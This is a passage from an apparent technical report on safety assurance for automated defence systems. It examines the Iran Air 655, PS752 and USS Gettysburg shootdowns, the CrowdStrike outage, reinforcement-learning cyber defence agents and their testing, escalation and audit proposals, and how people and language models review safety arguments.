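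Fogarty recommended no discipline. He judged that the captain had acted prudently given the information he used and the time he had, which was about 3 minutes and 40 seconds from when he first heard of a possible threat. Crist gave the air defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for passing on the altitude report without checking it, but the Secretary of Defense ordered the letter withdrawn.

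### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation and put its air defences around Tehran on high alert, but left the city's airspace open. About four hours later, a Tor-M1 launcher of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) fired two missiles at Flight PS752, which had just left Tehran's main international airport. All 176 people on board died. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft.

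Iran's accident investigators then published their account in stages. Their *Factual Report* of July 2020 stated that the launcher's crew had failed to align it with north, so every target appeared 107 degrees clockwise from its true direction. For example, an airliner to the south-east, at a bearing of 125 degrees, would have appeared on the screen to the south-west, at 232 degrees. That is the direction of Iraq, so an aircraft climbing away from Tehran's airport would have looked like an incoming target.

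Iran's final report, in March 2021, put the error at 105 degrees. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which a forensic team of public servants prepared, uses that figure. The difference of two degrees hardly matters for explaining the mistake. The team found no reason to doubt the times in Iran's reports:

| Tehran time | Event in Iran's account |
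|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He has had no reply and fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |

The head of the IRGC's aerospace force said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, 43 seconds passed between detection and launch, 20 of them after the attempted call. Those 20 seconds may be closer to what he meant, but waiting 20 seconds for an answer is different from having only ten seconds in total to decide.

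Iranian procedure required the coordination centre to identify the target and approve the shot. According to Iran, the operator's message never reached the centre, whose recordings contain no trace of it. Canada's team could not confirm that he had sent a message, but accepted that he probably fired without approval. The team thought Iran had likely delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but very probably not to individual operators.

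The missing approval mattered because the centre had information that the launcher's crew apparently lacked. Janes (2020) pointed out that the centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight and might have realised that the launcher was misaligned. Military clearance before take-off was the only precaution Iran had taken that applied to PS752. Iran said the clearance went as planned, but nothing it published shows that the flight details reached the launcher.

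Canada's forensic team concluded that the operator's commanders should have noticed the alignment error. According to the team's factual analysis, a launcher normally exchanges information with its command unit, so the directions on the launcher's screen would probably have disagreed with those from command. Nine flights had left the same airport that morning before PS752. Any of them could have revealed the error, because its true position was known and it would have appeared in the wrong part of the launcher's screen.

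This argument depends on when the launcher was operating. Iran said that its crew had moved it at 04:54 and kept it on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off. Four flights left in between. If the launcher was on standby, its crew may not have tracked those flights, and so may have had no chance to notice a wrong direction. The team thought it more likely that a launcher on high alert was operating soon after the move, and estimated that it had been operational for about six hours. That is a reasonable judgement about military practice, but only Iran had the evidence to confirm it.

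### Investigating without access

Canada's team had classified intelligence, public videos, photographs and Iran's own reports. Security cameras had filmed two launches about 30 seconds apart, which matched Iran's times. Photographs of debris matched the known design of the Tor's missile. Outsiders had no such evidence of the alignment setting or the operator's call. On alignment, the team could establish only that its information, including the launcher's technical specifications, was "consistent with a misalignment".

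International rules put Iran in charge of the accident investigation because the aircraft had crashed there. Iran's investigators declared the military's actions outside their scope, although soldiers had fired the missiles. Workers had bulldozed the crash site within hours. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* explains that Canada could appoint an expert to receive information and follow the investigation's progress because it had lost many citizens. But the rules did not allow the board to share what it learned with the Canadian government's forensic team.

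Iran's final report describes something close to a general safety claim. Before the attack on the bases, the military had assessed the risk of misidentifying a civil aircraft, rating it very high for flights crossing the border with Iraq, high for four air routes near the border, and low for departures from Tehran. After the shootdown, the military repeated the assessment with the operator's errors included and again found that PS752 had been safe to fly.

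Iran in effect treated the loss as a residual failure, a rare error that did not discredit the original assessment, though it did not use that term. The evidence does not support this view. By Iran's own account, the launcher was out of alignment and the operator broke procedure, so two applicability conditions had failed. Canada's team also rejected the low risk rating, because Iran had placed launchers on high alert under the flight paths of a busy airport and warned no airlines. Iran's assessment gave the same rating whether or not it included the errors that killed 176 people, so it was probably not measuring the right risk.

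### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. American jets had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. As the jets returned to the carrier, the *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

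The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The fullest published account is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the report at length and draws on a briefing by Navy officials. The article describes problems that had been building for weeks.

The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had rejoined it three days before the shooting. Its crew had no part in planning the attack on Yemen. Training had suffered before the deployment, and the investigators found that this "adversely impacted interoperability" between the cruiser and the carrier's air wing, according to Task & Purpose.

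The ship's equipment was also unreliable. Its IFF system failed intermittently in several ways, sometimes displaying old data and sometimes not matching IFF replies with the radar picture that ships and aircraft share. Link 16, the data link through which friendly aircraft report their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment, according to an account on Ubiratã Online.

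On the night of the shootdown, a helicopter was landing on the *Gettysburg*, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the engagements. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. While the jets were on their way back, a new team took over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reported that nobody had told them the IFF was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

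The new team's ignorance of the fault may have been worse than the fault itself. A crew that knows its IFF is broken can disregard a missing reply and look for other evidence, but a crew that thinks it is working will take the missing reply as a sign that the aircraft is hostile. On the *Gettysburg*, the warning depended on one shift telling the next, whereas a runtime monitor could test the equipment and warn whoever is on duty.

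The ship normally had several ways to recognise a returning jet, including IFF, Link 16 and shared radar tracks. A safety case could not treat these as independent safeguards, because problems in the ship's interoperability system could affect more than one of them at once.

### "The totality of information available"

The investigators judged that the commanding officer should not have fired, given "the totality of information available" to him. They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also listed the faulty IFF and data link and the crew's lack of proficiency. Some of these problems resulted from decisions beyond his control, but the investigators still held him responsible because he had been able to understand them and reduce their effects. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have identified the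 jets as friendly.

The word "available" therefore includes what the officer could have learned from his own ship and crew, as well as what he had in mind when he fired. Fogarty gave more weight to what had reached the captain of the *Vincennes*. If Fogarty had applied the later standard, the correct altitude on the consoles would have counted against the captain, even though the captain's adviser told him the opposite.

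The public cannot check the *Gettysburg* finding in detail. Breaking Defense (2025) described the report as the most heavily redacted of the four the Navy released on the carrier's deployment. News accounts disagree about what it contains. Breaking Defense quotes it as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", while TWZ quotes "neither responsible nor prudent". Air Force Times puts the launches at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m., and TWZ shortly before 2 a.m. local time. Different time zones may explain much of that gap, but anyone comparing the shots with a log of IFF faults would need the exact time.

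The Navy's own summary gives even less information about the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to a lack of integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup", by which the Navy means crew members speaking up when something looks wrong. The summary mentions neither the IFF nor the data link, so someone who read only that would conclude that only people had failed.

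Officials were more open at the briefing, saying that the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. If the same software flaw exists across the fleet, any claim in an assurance case that these ships reliably recognise friendly aircraft never had adequate support, even for a ship in perfect repair, whereas a broken part on one ship would mean that its equipment differed from what the case describes. The flaw alone was probably not enough to cause a shootdown, though, since other ships had it too. The *Gettysburg* also had an uninformed watch and little recent practice with the carrier's aircraft.

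### Separating crew, equipment and assurance

None of the three reviews published a comparison with an assurance case. The table assesses how far their evidence would support such a comparison.

| Shootdown | Crew error | Equipment state | Inadequate assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Firm evidence of wrong reports, but their effect on the decision is disputed | Firm evidence, from the recordings | Implied by the recommendations on design and training |
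| PS752 | Likely, but the details come mainly from Iran | Misalignment likely, but outsiders could not inspect the launcher | Strong evidence from the open airspace and the lack of warnings |
| *Gettysburg* | Firm finding, with many details redacted | Serious faults found, but the exact state at launch is not public | Officials acknowledged a flaw across the fleet |

The three columns overlap, and one mistake on the *Vincennes* belongs in all of them. The operator forgot to move the area his IFF device was monitoring, which was a crew error. But a better device would have followed the aircraft automatically, and a more realistic test might have exposed the problem before the ship went to the Gulf. A reviewer who considers only the crew error will recommend retraining and leave the device as it is.

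Poor access made some of the three questions harder to answer than others. Canada could show that Iran's precautions were inadequate because much of the evidence was public, including the flights that took off that morning and the lack of any warning to airlines. It could not verify the launcher's alignment, which would have taken a few minutes with access to the launcher and its stored data. An outside reviewer may therefore be able to show that a general safety claim was weak, but not which weakness led to a particular shot.

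A reviewer also has to know which system fired. When three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, early accounts attributed the losses to ground-based air defences, but later reports attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter. If the later reports are right, the safety case for the air defence batteries is irrelevant to those shots, and investigators would need the records of the fighter, its pilot and whoever was directing it.

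## Assurance of automated cyber defence

Investigators of cyber defences have one advantage over investigators of shootdowns, because a computer that the software wrongly cut off from its network still exists and they can examine it.

### What the software does by itself

Many organisations use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which puts a small program called a sensor on each computer. The software can stop other programs, block traffic or isolate the machine without waiting for a person. Vendors also send new detection rules to sensors that are already running. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) says that Microsoft Defender XDR, the market leader, responds fully automatically unless the customer changes the setting. Customers can exclude particular accounts, but they cannot see how the software reached an individual decision to contain a user.

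The usual harm is lost service, such as a payroll server that goes offline on payday. Restoring one server is often easy, but the same mistake can affect thousands of computers at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each new detection rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly isolating any one of them. If the errors are independent, each rule isolates about ten computers, which the help desk can fix in an afternoon. If the computers are identical, a rule may isolate either all of them or none, so about one rule in 1,000 shuts the company down and the rest do no harm. Both cases average ten isolated computers per rule, so a limit on errors per computer, like the fictional gun's limit per track, would not distinguish between them.

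### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its Falcon sensor that made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update made the sensor itself crash. Falcon had not mistaken a harmless program for an attack.

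CrowdStrike updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the sensor, which contain new code, and by sending out smaller "channel files" between versions, with criteria for detecting new kinds of attack. Each set of criteria fills in the fields of a template built into the sensor. A component called the Content Interpreter then compares the criteria with what is happening on the computer.

Sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024, added a template for attacks that misuse named pipes and other ways for Windows programs to exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because every completed template had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value.

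One of the two forms that CrowdStrike added on 19 July had a specific criterion in field 21. The interpreter tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list and reached an invalid memory address. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Several checks had failed to detect the fault.

| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the fault |
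|---|---|---|
| Automated development tests | 12 test cases, on all supported versions of Windows | Every form had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | A test form that matched any possible value | It never made the interpreter read field 21 |
| Earlier updates | Several forms on customers' computers | They also had wildcards in field 21 |
| Content Validator | Each new form, compared with the template's definition | The definition listed 21 fields, so the form looked valid |
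| Microsoft's certification of the sensor | The sensor with the channel files of that date | The faulty file did not exist yet |

CrowdStrike was in effect relying on a general claim that the sensor could safely handle any form the validator accepted. Its evidence supported only a narrower claim, about forms with a wildcard in field 21. The company sent out the first such form on 5 March, according to Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024). Customers then had more than four months of trouble-free use, but none of that use tested the sensor for this fault.

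This fits the finding that a claim never had adequate support. The configuration had also changed, though an investigator who checked only the sensor's version number would have missed it. CrowdStrike stresses that channel files are "configuration data", not code. The distinction may matter for certification, but an assurance case has to cover both, since either can crash the computer.

Some of CrowdStrike's fixes dealt with this particular fault. From 25 July the interpreter checked that a value existed before reading it, and from 27 July the build tools checked that the number of values matched the template. The company also corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values and, for sensors that still supplied 20, limited field 21 to wildcards.

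Other changes should help against faults nobody has found yet. Automated tests now try a specific criterion in every field of every template, and CrowdStrike tests each new form before release instead of relying on a test of the template. It also releases forms in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and lets customers choose when to receive them. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, the fault would have affected about 80,000 computers before anyone could stop it. But staged release delays protection against new attacks for the later groups.

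### Agents that learn to defend

People wrote CrowdStrike's detection criteria, but researchers are also developing agents that learn how to respond to an attack. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on the results. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A defending agent sees partial information about a simulated network, such as which computers have raised an alert. At each step it can scan a computer, block it, restore it or do nothing. Other programs play the attacker and the ordinary users. Training happens in a simulator because the agent learns by making thousands of mistakes, which would be unacceptable on a working network.

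In one example from Hicks and colleagues, the agent loses 2 points when a computer is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a computer and gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose the 2-point penalty applies at every step, an intruder would stay for ten steps, and restoring the computer removes the intruder at once. Restoring then scores better whenever the chance of compromise exceeds 5.5 per cent, so to maximise its score the agent should restore even computers that are 94 per cent likely to be clean. Whoever sets the rewards decides how much needless disruption to accept, and an assurance case would have to justify that choice.

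The agent's performance also has to carry over from the simulator to a real network. Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between the two into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers unrealistic computers, users and attackers. If the simulated users are less active than real ones, for example, the agent may learn to treat ordinary work as an attack. The modelling gap comes from reducing a network to a short list of observations, actions and rewards. In a simulator, an agent might take one action per step while everything else waits, but programs on a real network keep running while the agent acts.

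### Britain's ARCD programme

Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) spent four years on such agents, mainly for military systems. It ended in March 2025 after funding more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the development of agents. Dstl paid for the work, and the defence company QinetiQ developed a process for testing the agents.

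QinetiQ's process has six phases, which its public summary doesn't name. According to the summary, evaluators repeat cycles of testing and improvement, gather evidence to reduce uncertainty, and keep an updated list of the main risks. They have to establish whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose, and they measure success by whether the military mission can continue rather than by how many attacks the agent stops.

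In a demonstration, three companies trained agents in PrimAITE, a simulator, and a fourth, QinetiQ, tested the best one in PalisAIDE, a more realistic network of virtual machines. The evaluators measured how the mission fared with no attack and no defender, how much an attack harmed it, and how well the agent restored it. They also ran the agent with no attack to see whether it would disrupt the mission by itself. The equivalent test for an air defence battery is to fly friendly aircraft past it. The public results of Patriot's 2013 tests did not include such a test.

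The evaluators found that differences between the two environments affected the agent, and concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. QinetiQ's summary gives no figures. It lists "acceptance frameworks" among the work remaining before deployment, so the six phases produce evidence but do not establish how much is enough.

ARCD also tried agents on more realistic equipment, including a drone and a stand-in for the system that runs a Royal Navy ship's machinery. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a white paper on the programme, lists defence against a "real" attack on a "real" network among its headline outcomes (the quotation marks are the paper's).

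### From simulator to cyber range

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, is the most detailed public test of such a transfer. The researchers trained agents on 2 million simulated steps and then moved them to a cyber range, a laboratory network for security exercises. The range had 37 virtual machines, an automated attacker, and simulated staff who exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds the agent's software collected new alerts, and the agent could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

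The researchers ran 134 two-hour episodes. The defender received a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender had shut down or blocked, with higher penalties for more important machines. The table gives the average total penalty with simulated staff present; lower is better. One version of the attacker explored widely, and the other followed the fastest route to the payroll server.

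| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with some false and missed alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender led to more harm than having no defender. The agent trained on perfect alerts kept the attacker out of most machines, but 89 per cent of the harm came from its own shutdowns and blocks. The agent trained with errors was better than no defender against the exploring attacker, but its results varied so much that seven or eight episodes per combination are too few to be sure. The human result comes from only five people.

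False alarms explain much of this. The better agent was trained with a false alert rate of 1 per cent for each type of attacker action at each step, but on the range, with staff at work, the rate was 3.3 per cent. The researchers report no simulator scores for comparison, so the experiment shows how well the agents worked on the range but not how much worse they did there than in the simulator.

Other studies have measured the loss. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved agents between platforms without retraining, and the agents' win rate fell from 60.5 to 45.2 per cent, although there was no loss between closely matched platforms. These were attacking agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to defenders. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, cite an earlier result from CybORG, a widely used simulator, where agents succeeded only 66 per cent of the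 time on a matching network of virtual machines.

Du and Kiekintveld avoided the transfer by training a defender directly on an eight-machine network for three days. The defender lost about half as many points as agents that used two standard learning methods. They call the network "operational" but explain that it had no real users or attackers. The Swedish range had none either, so neither experiment shows how an agent would perform in a working company.

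The Swedish team also reports that its automated attacker malfunctioned for several rounds while the researchers thought the defenders were stopping it. They noticed only when they compared the defenders with having no defender. Without that comparison, an assurance case based on how rarely attacks succeeded would have presented a broken attacker as evidence of a good defence.

### Replaying a decision

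An investigator with good records can repeat a cyber decision almost exactly. The agents in the Swedish experiment were deterministic and kept no memory apart from a stored database of alerts, so the same database always produced the same action. An investigator could delete one alert, run the agent again and see whether its action changed. Engineers can do something similar with recorded radar data, but they need a special rig and can't recreate the original flight. The Swedish team, by contrast, restored all 37 machines to the same saved state before every episode.

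A digital fingerprint can also confirm which version was running, if it covers the detection rules as well as the program. The CrowdStrike investigation had more direct evidence of a cause than most weapons investigations have had. The memory saved from a crashed computer contained the faulting instruction, the request for a 21st value, and a list of 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

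Replay can also help explain a learned decision. Revell (2023) wrote in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* that ARCD researchers used it alongside calculations of how much each input contributed. But Revell warned against confusing the quality of an explanation with the quality of the agent's performance. An agent may be wrong to isolate a computer even when the explanation of its decision is clear.

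Commercial products are harder to replay. Prinos and Brush tested Microsoft Defender XDR on eight machines, using an automated attack tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In two tests run two days apart with the same settings, the number of times Defender's automated response blocked a contained account rose from 111 to 991. The team was not yet fully clearing old alerts between tests, and Defender treats a machine as riskier when alerts build up, so the earlier attacks may explain part of the rise. An investigator who confirmed that the settings matched would still not know why the product had behaved differently, so the decision record would also need to include the risk scores and alerts the product held at the time.

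The product's logs also had gaps. For some rules, the product reports each program at most once an hour and gives only the time of the first event. The attack tool recorded 15 actions that the defences had apparently stopped, and two of them were missing from the defensive logs the team checked. The sample is small, but it shows why a second source of records is useful.

Even a complete log of commands may not show what happened. On the Swedish range, some orders to isolate a machine failed because a queue was full. An early version of the blocking command also cut the machine off from the monitoring system, so alerts from the machine stopped, and an investigator could easily have concluded that the attack was over.

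### Was the computer really compromised?

A replay can show that the software followed its rules without showing whether the computer it isolated had an intruder, because it adds no evidence to the alerts the software received. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, the defender receives alerts but never directly observes a compromise. An administrator's routine health check can produce the same port scan as an attacker looking for a way in.

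On a cyber range, researchers can check the attacker's log to see whether an alert came from a real attack. A company has no such log, so it has to rely on base rates and forensic examination. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 per cent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks. If software isolated a computer after every alert, it would almost always be wrong, so it has to combine alerts or wait for stronger evidence.

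Forensic examiners can search the isolated computer for malicious files or stolen passwords. If they find an intruder's tools and can date them to before the isolation, that largely settles whether the computer was compromised when it was isolated. If they find nothing, the computer may have been clean, or the evidence may have disappeared. Restarting a computer, one of the defensive actions in Du and Kiekintveld's experiment, erases malicious programs that exist only in memory. Saving a copy of the memory first would preserve that evidence but give the intruder a little more time.

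Investigators also can't determine from a log what would have happened without the isolation. They can't find out by restoring the network either, because they can't make a human attacker repeat the same choices.

### Proposals for audits and escalation

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) recommends that autonomous agents record their decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can review actions that happened too fast to follow. It also recommends that policymakers set targets for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be, based on the risk of the decisions it may take.

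A more detailed proposal comes from Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, who focus on power grids. Operators would write down in advance which actions the software may take by itself, which equipment it must never touch, how long its actions may last and what it does if its sensors fail. It might be free to isolate part of a network, for instance, but not to change the safety logic of a protective relay. The software would hand over to a person, or switch to a more restricted mode, under this rule:

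t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is time and T is the time limit. Confidence is the software's estimate of how likely its assessment is to be correct, risk is the likely damage from acting, and externality is the effect on networks that other organisations run. Each τ is a threshold that operators and regulators would have to set.

Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest no values, and any choice involves a trade-off. Any one of the four conditions can trigger the rule, so if each wrongly triggers in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the others, the software will escalate needlessly in about 19 per cent. The confidence figure also comes from the software under review, and an agent trained on unrealistic users may report high confidence when it is wrong. The proposal does require operators to measure both needless and missed escalations.

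For audits, Yazdinejad and colleagues want a record that links each event to the data the software received, the assessment it made and the action it took. The record would include the model and policy versions and be cryptographically protected against tampering. An outside reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision and its timing. The hourly reporting that Prinos and Brush found would not allow this, however securely the vendor stored the logs.

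The escalation rule would probably not have caught the CrowdStrike failure, because the rule applies to defensive actions, not updates, and the sensor crashed before it could assess any threat. Operators could close part of that gap by treating each new channel file as a policy change that needs its own version number and approval. They could also set a threshold for the whole fleet. Isolating one laptop may be well within the permitted risk, but if the same rule is about to isolate 500 within a minute, a person should find out whether a large attack is under way or the rule is wrong.

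## How reviewers test a case before and after a decision

An audit record like the one Yazdinejad and colleagues propose is useful only if someone can compare it with the assurance case and find flaws in both. Before approval, reviewers judge whether the argument supports its claim. After a harmful action, they also have to work out whether the argument applied to that action.

### The review before approval

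Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, set out four stages of review in 2007, and the GSN standard now builds on them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages. A reviewer of the fictional gun's case would first trace each claim to its evidence, and then look for loops and for claims with nothing beneath them. Third, the reviewer would check that every term is clear enough to judge, and would find that "resembled" in claim 1.3 is not. In the fourth and last stage, the reviewer would ask whether the evidence is enough and look for defeaters.

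The last stage is the hardest, and reviewers may never reach it. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly called digging an argument out of such material "industrial archaeology". Reviewers who spend their time on it may comment on the presentation rather than the reasoning. They also tend to know less about the system than the case's authors assume.

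### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. They judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked every step that seemed wrong, then agreed on which of these steps contained real fallacies.

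| Safety case | Amount reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column can be calculated from the other counts. In the waste case, the two reviewers later decided that one of the three fallacies reviewer A had reported was sound reasoning. Only 8 of the remaining 45 fallacies had been noticed by both reviewers.

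Some of this gap comes from how the reviewers counted. The first case repeated the same weak inference many times. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked every instance. The reviewers also disagreed about substance. Each found two ambiguous phrases in that case, but neither marked a phrase that the other had.

In one typical mistake, the authors gave four reasons for believing that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified parts of the programme. Both reviewers caught a more serious error in the airspace case. Its authors argued that the whole airspace would be safe if each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to the next region. A warship would have a similar gap if its gun and radar passed their tests separately but were never tested together.

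The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, reviewer B found four of reviewer A's ten fallacies, so B may have found about 40 per cent of the total. B found eight, which suggests there were about 20, six more than the pair found together. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from marked and recaptured animals. The estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all the fallacies were equally easy to spot. If some were hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher.

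Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories, drawing on five general lists from philosophy and logic. The examples below apply the categories to the gun.

| Category | Example for the gun |
|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | Defining a non-hostile track as one the software doesn't fire at |
| Diversionary arguments | Forty pages about the gun's barrel under a claim about classification |
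| Fallacious appeals | Accepting an error rate because other navies do |
| Mathematical fallacies | Counting 3,000 flights by the same 30 drones as independent trials |
| Unsupported assertions | Stating that no other causes of error exist, without having searched for any |
| Anecdotal arguments | Concluding from one patrol that the gun always ignores gulls |
| Omission of key evidence | Testing the radar and the classifier but not the link between them |
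| Linguistic fallacies | Using "resembled" for speed in one claim and for type of aircraft in another |

The list leaves out wilful deception and wishful thinking, because neither is likely to appear openly in a safety argument. That is reasonable for a guide to reading arguments, but a reviewer who reads only the argument can't find evidence that was left out of it. If the gun's testers discarded two trials in which it fired at gulls, a reviewer would need the original log to find out.

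### Surveys and missing experiments

In the NASA-funded *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill described twelve uses of assurance cases in different industries and reviewed methods for evaluating the cases. The same team then studied whether assurance cases do any good, surveying more than 50 sources and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017) lists seven claimed benefits, with the evidence for and against each.

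The nine practitioners interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) generally liked assurance cases and found them helpful for explaining safety arguments to colleagues from other disciplines. They complained about poor tools, a bad fit with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people. Interviews show what people find useful, which may differ from what helps them find mistakes.

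Only an experiment can measure that, and researchers have proposed more experiments than they have run. Greenwell and colleagues planned to give students and engineers a mixture of sound and faulty arguments, to test whether the list of fallacies helped them judge the arguments more accurately. Graydon (2015) surveyed work on writing safety arguments in formal logic, could not tell whether formal logic improves the arguments, and also suggested experiments to find out. Formal logic helps eliminate some kinds of error, but it may exclude reviewers who can't read it.

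Testing whether a new notation helps reviewers find planted flaws would take many people. Suppose reviewers normally catch 40 per cent of the flaws, and the notation raises this to 60 per cent. If each reviewer looks for one flaw, researchers need nearly 100 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Giving each reviewer several flaws would reduce the number of reviewers needed, but not proportionally, because a careful reviewer tends to find more of all of them. Few organisations can spare 200 safety engineers for an afternoon, and students may not perform like engineers.

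### Language models as reviewers

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues noted that manual review needs expensive expertise and proposed software to do part of it. Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases. Each model reviewed each case under each of Kelly's four headings, with three styles of instruction and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews.

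The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about individual cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts a difference between 2 and 3 the same as a difference between 1 and 5.

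The reviews were better when the instructions broke the task into steps and included an example. On the researchers' own scale, where 1 is again best, DeepSeek-R1 improved from an average of 2.92 to 1.95. All the models still made things up. In the case for a pain-relief pump, two claims mistakenly had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence when only one did. The models also criticised cases for relying on documents that existed but that the models had not been given, a problem that would be common in a military review.

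The main weakness of the study is that nobody knew how many flaws the cases contained, so it can't show how many the models missed. The exception is simple errors such as duplicate labels, of which the models usually found at least half. One researcher rated all 960 reviews, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Planting known flaws in the cases would test both models and people more fairly.

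### Searching the case after a failure

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport had software to warn controllers about aircraft that were too low. It was designed to cover a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles, but it gave so many false alarms that local managers and the FAA set it to ignore everything within 54. That left a ring with less than 4 per cent of the original area.

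Greenwell and Knight trace the setting's history in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?* The setting took effect in February 1995. An inspector noted it that July but recommended no action, a software update in 1996 preserved it, and an inspection in 1997 missed it. After the crash, investigators ran a simulation without the setting, and the software gave a warning 64 seconds before impact. The official report listed the setting as a contributing factor. Greenwell and Knight thought the report should have gone further. They saw the underlying problem as the FAA letting sites change the software without examining the effect on safety. Before and after Guam, investigators of crashes near Washington and Houston also found wrong settings in the same system.

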